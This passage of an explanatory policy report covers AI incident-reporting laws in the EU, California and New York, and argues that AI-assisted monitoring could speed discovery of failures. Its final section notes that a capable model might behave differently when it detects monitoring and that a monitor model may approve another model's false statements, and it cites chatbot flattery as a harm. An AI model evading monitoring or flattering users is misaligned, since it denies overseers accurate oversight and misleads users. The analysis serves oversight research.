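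A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the parts of the Act that lawmakers did not postpone kept their starting date of 2 August 2026. Article 73 was one of those parts. But the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as biometric identification, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Since Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, it probably binds almost nobody until those rules start.

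Article 72 has the same gap. It is the more important of the two articles for discovering failures because it requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them for problems after release, under a written plan. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan.

Many existing systems may stay outside the rules even after 2027. A high-risk system already in use on the starting date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, but providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A flawed system that its maker never improves could therefore remain exempt from the monitoring duty for longer than one that gets regular updates.

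The Act treats general-purpose models separately. According to Uuk, the Commission is already using the Act to gather information from AI companies about incidents. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which campaign groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers warn that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

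California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first American law of its kind, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts its 15-day reporting deadline with the 72 hours in an earlier bill, which the governor vetoed. New York has now chosen 72 hours, and its state portal for developers opened on 10 November 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and adds that a similar law in Illinois starts in 2027.

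Both state laws are aimed at disasters. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) describes New York's narrow definition of critical safety incidents, which include a loss of control over a model, or a theft of its weights, that leads to death or injury. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. GPT-4o's flattery and Grok's sexualised images would probably not have qualified. A user's chatbot-related psychosis would probably not have qualified either, since the developer had not lost control of the model in any obvious sense.

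A different EU rule does address cases like Grok's. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems whose purpose is to make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards, including measures to correct misuse that people observe or report. This puts pressure on companies to act on reports without waiting for a regulator's incident deadline.

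### Why the clocks start too late

All three reporting deadlines begin once a company knows about an incident or has strong reason to suspect one, so they can shorten the response but do much less to speed up discovery.

Suppose a failure harms 100 people a day and the company finds it after 180 days. If a 72-hour reporting deadline leads the company to repair it three days after finding it, instead of the 15 it would take under a longer deadline, the number of people harmed falls from 19,500 to 18,300, or about 6%. If the company had found the failure after three days, the same change would reduce the number from 1,800 to 600. A strict deadline therefore reduces harm by a larger share when the failure was already quick to find. The example overstates the benefit of deadlines, because a company can send a report on time and still take months to fix the problem.

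A reporting deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident could also discourage it from looking for one. If its staff never examine a worrying pattern, they may never learn enough to trigger the duty to report. New York's law partly deals with this. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), a company can't postpone the deadline by delaying its formal conclusion, but the reporting period still doesn't begin until the company has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

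Reporting could still speed up discovery indirectly. A company that faces fines for late reports has a reason to make sure its customer service staff recognise an incident and know whom to tell. An authority that receives reports from several companies may also notice a pattern that none of them could see alone. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* lists early detection of risks as one aim of Article 73.

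In New York, members of the public will be able to report incidents too, which could bring in cases that a company missed or ignored. The state office must review developers' reports, but it can choose whether to review those from the public.

How much anyone else learns will depend on what the authorities share. New York's incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymised totals, once a year from 2028. Secrecy makes it safer for a company to describe a security weakness candidly, but it also stops users and outside researchers from checking whether they have seen the same failure. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests letting states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help officials find patterns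 across states without making the details public.

### Whether AI monitoring can keep up

The best argument for AI-assisted monitoring is that it can grow with the service. If checking a conversation takes 1% of the computing power needed to produce it, checking every conversation adds about 1% to the computing power needed at any scale. A fixed team of human reviewers covers a smaller share of conversations as use grows. If use grows tenfold and the team still reads 7,000 flags a day, it still finds 50 cases, but out of ten times as many. The team takes as long as before to discover a failure, and ten times as much harm is done in the meantime.

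AI models can also look for failures that nobody has listed. If they audited 100 times as many conversations as OpenAI checked after GPT-5.4's release, they could in principle catch new behaviours 100 times rarer. In a service with a billion daily uses, a behaviour could then go unnoticed only if it occurred fewer than about 300 times a day. Such an audit would also produce many more false leads, so other models would have to check most of them.

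Using one model to monitor another depends on the monitoring model recognising failures. If the two models learned from similar data, the monitor may share the other model's errors and approve its false statements. A capable model might also behave differently when it detects monitoring. Some of the researchers in the NIST review expect that keeping agents' reasoning readable will either reduce performance or require more computing power. A company competing to release the best model may therefore be reluctant to do it.

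AI monitors could do better than people at spotting gradual harm within long conversations, because they can read months of messages in minutes. A developer would have to let them connect a user's conversations over time, which is more intrusive than checking each one separately. A developer that deletes conversations after 30 days to protect privacy can't trace a change that took six months. Keeping them longer would help detect the slowest harms, but would expose more private messages if somebody stole the data.

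More computing power can't recover evidence that was never in the logs. A person who becomes ill may stop using the chatbot, and researchers can't tell from their messages whether they would have become ill without it. A developer could ask volunteers to let independent researchers link their conversations to their medical records. As calculated earlier, detecting even a doubled risk of psychosis would take a year of data from tens of thousands of users and as many similar people who don't use chatbots. An AI system could read those conversations in a day, but collecting the data would still take a year.
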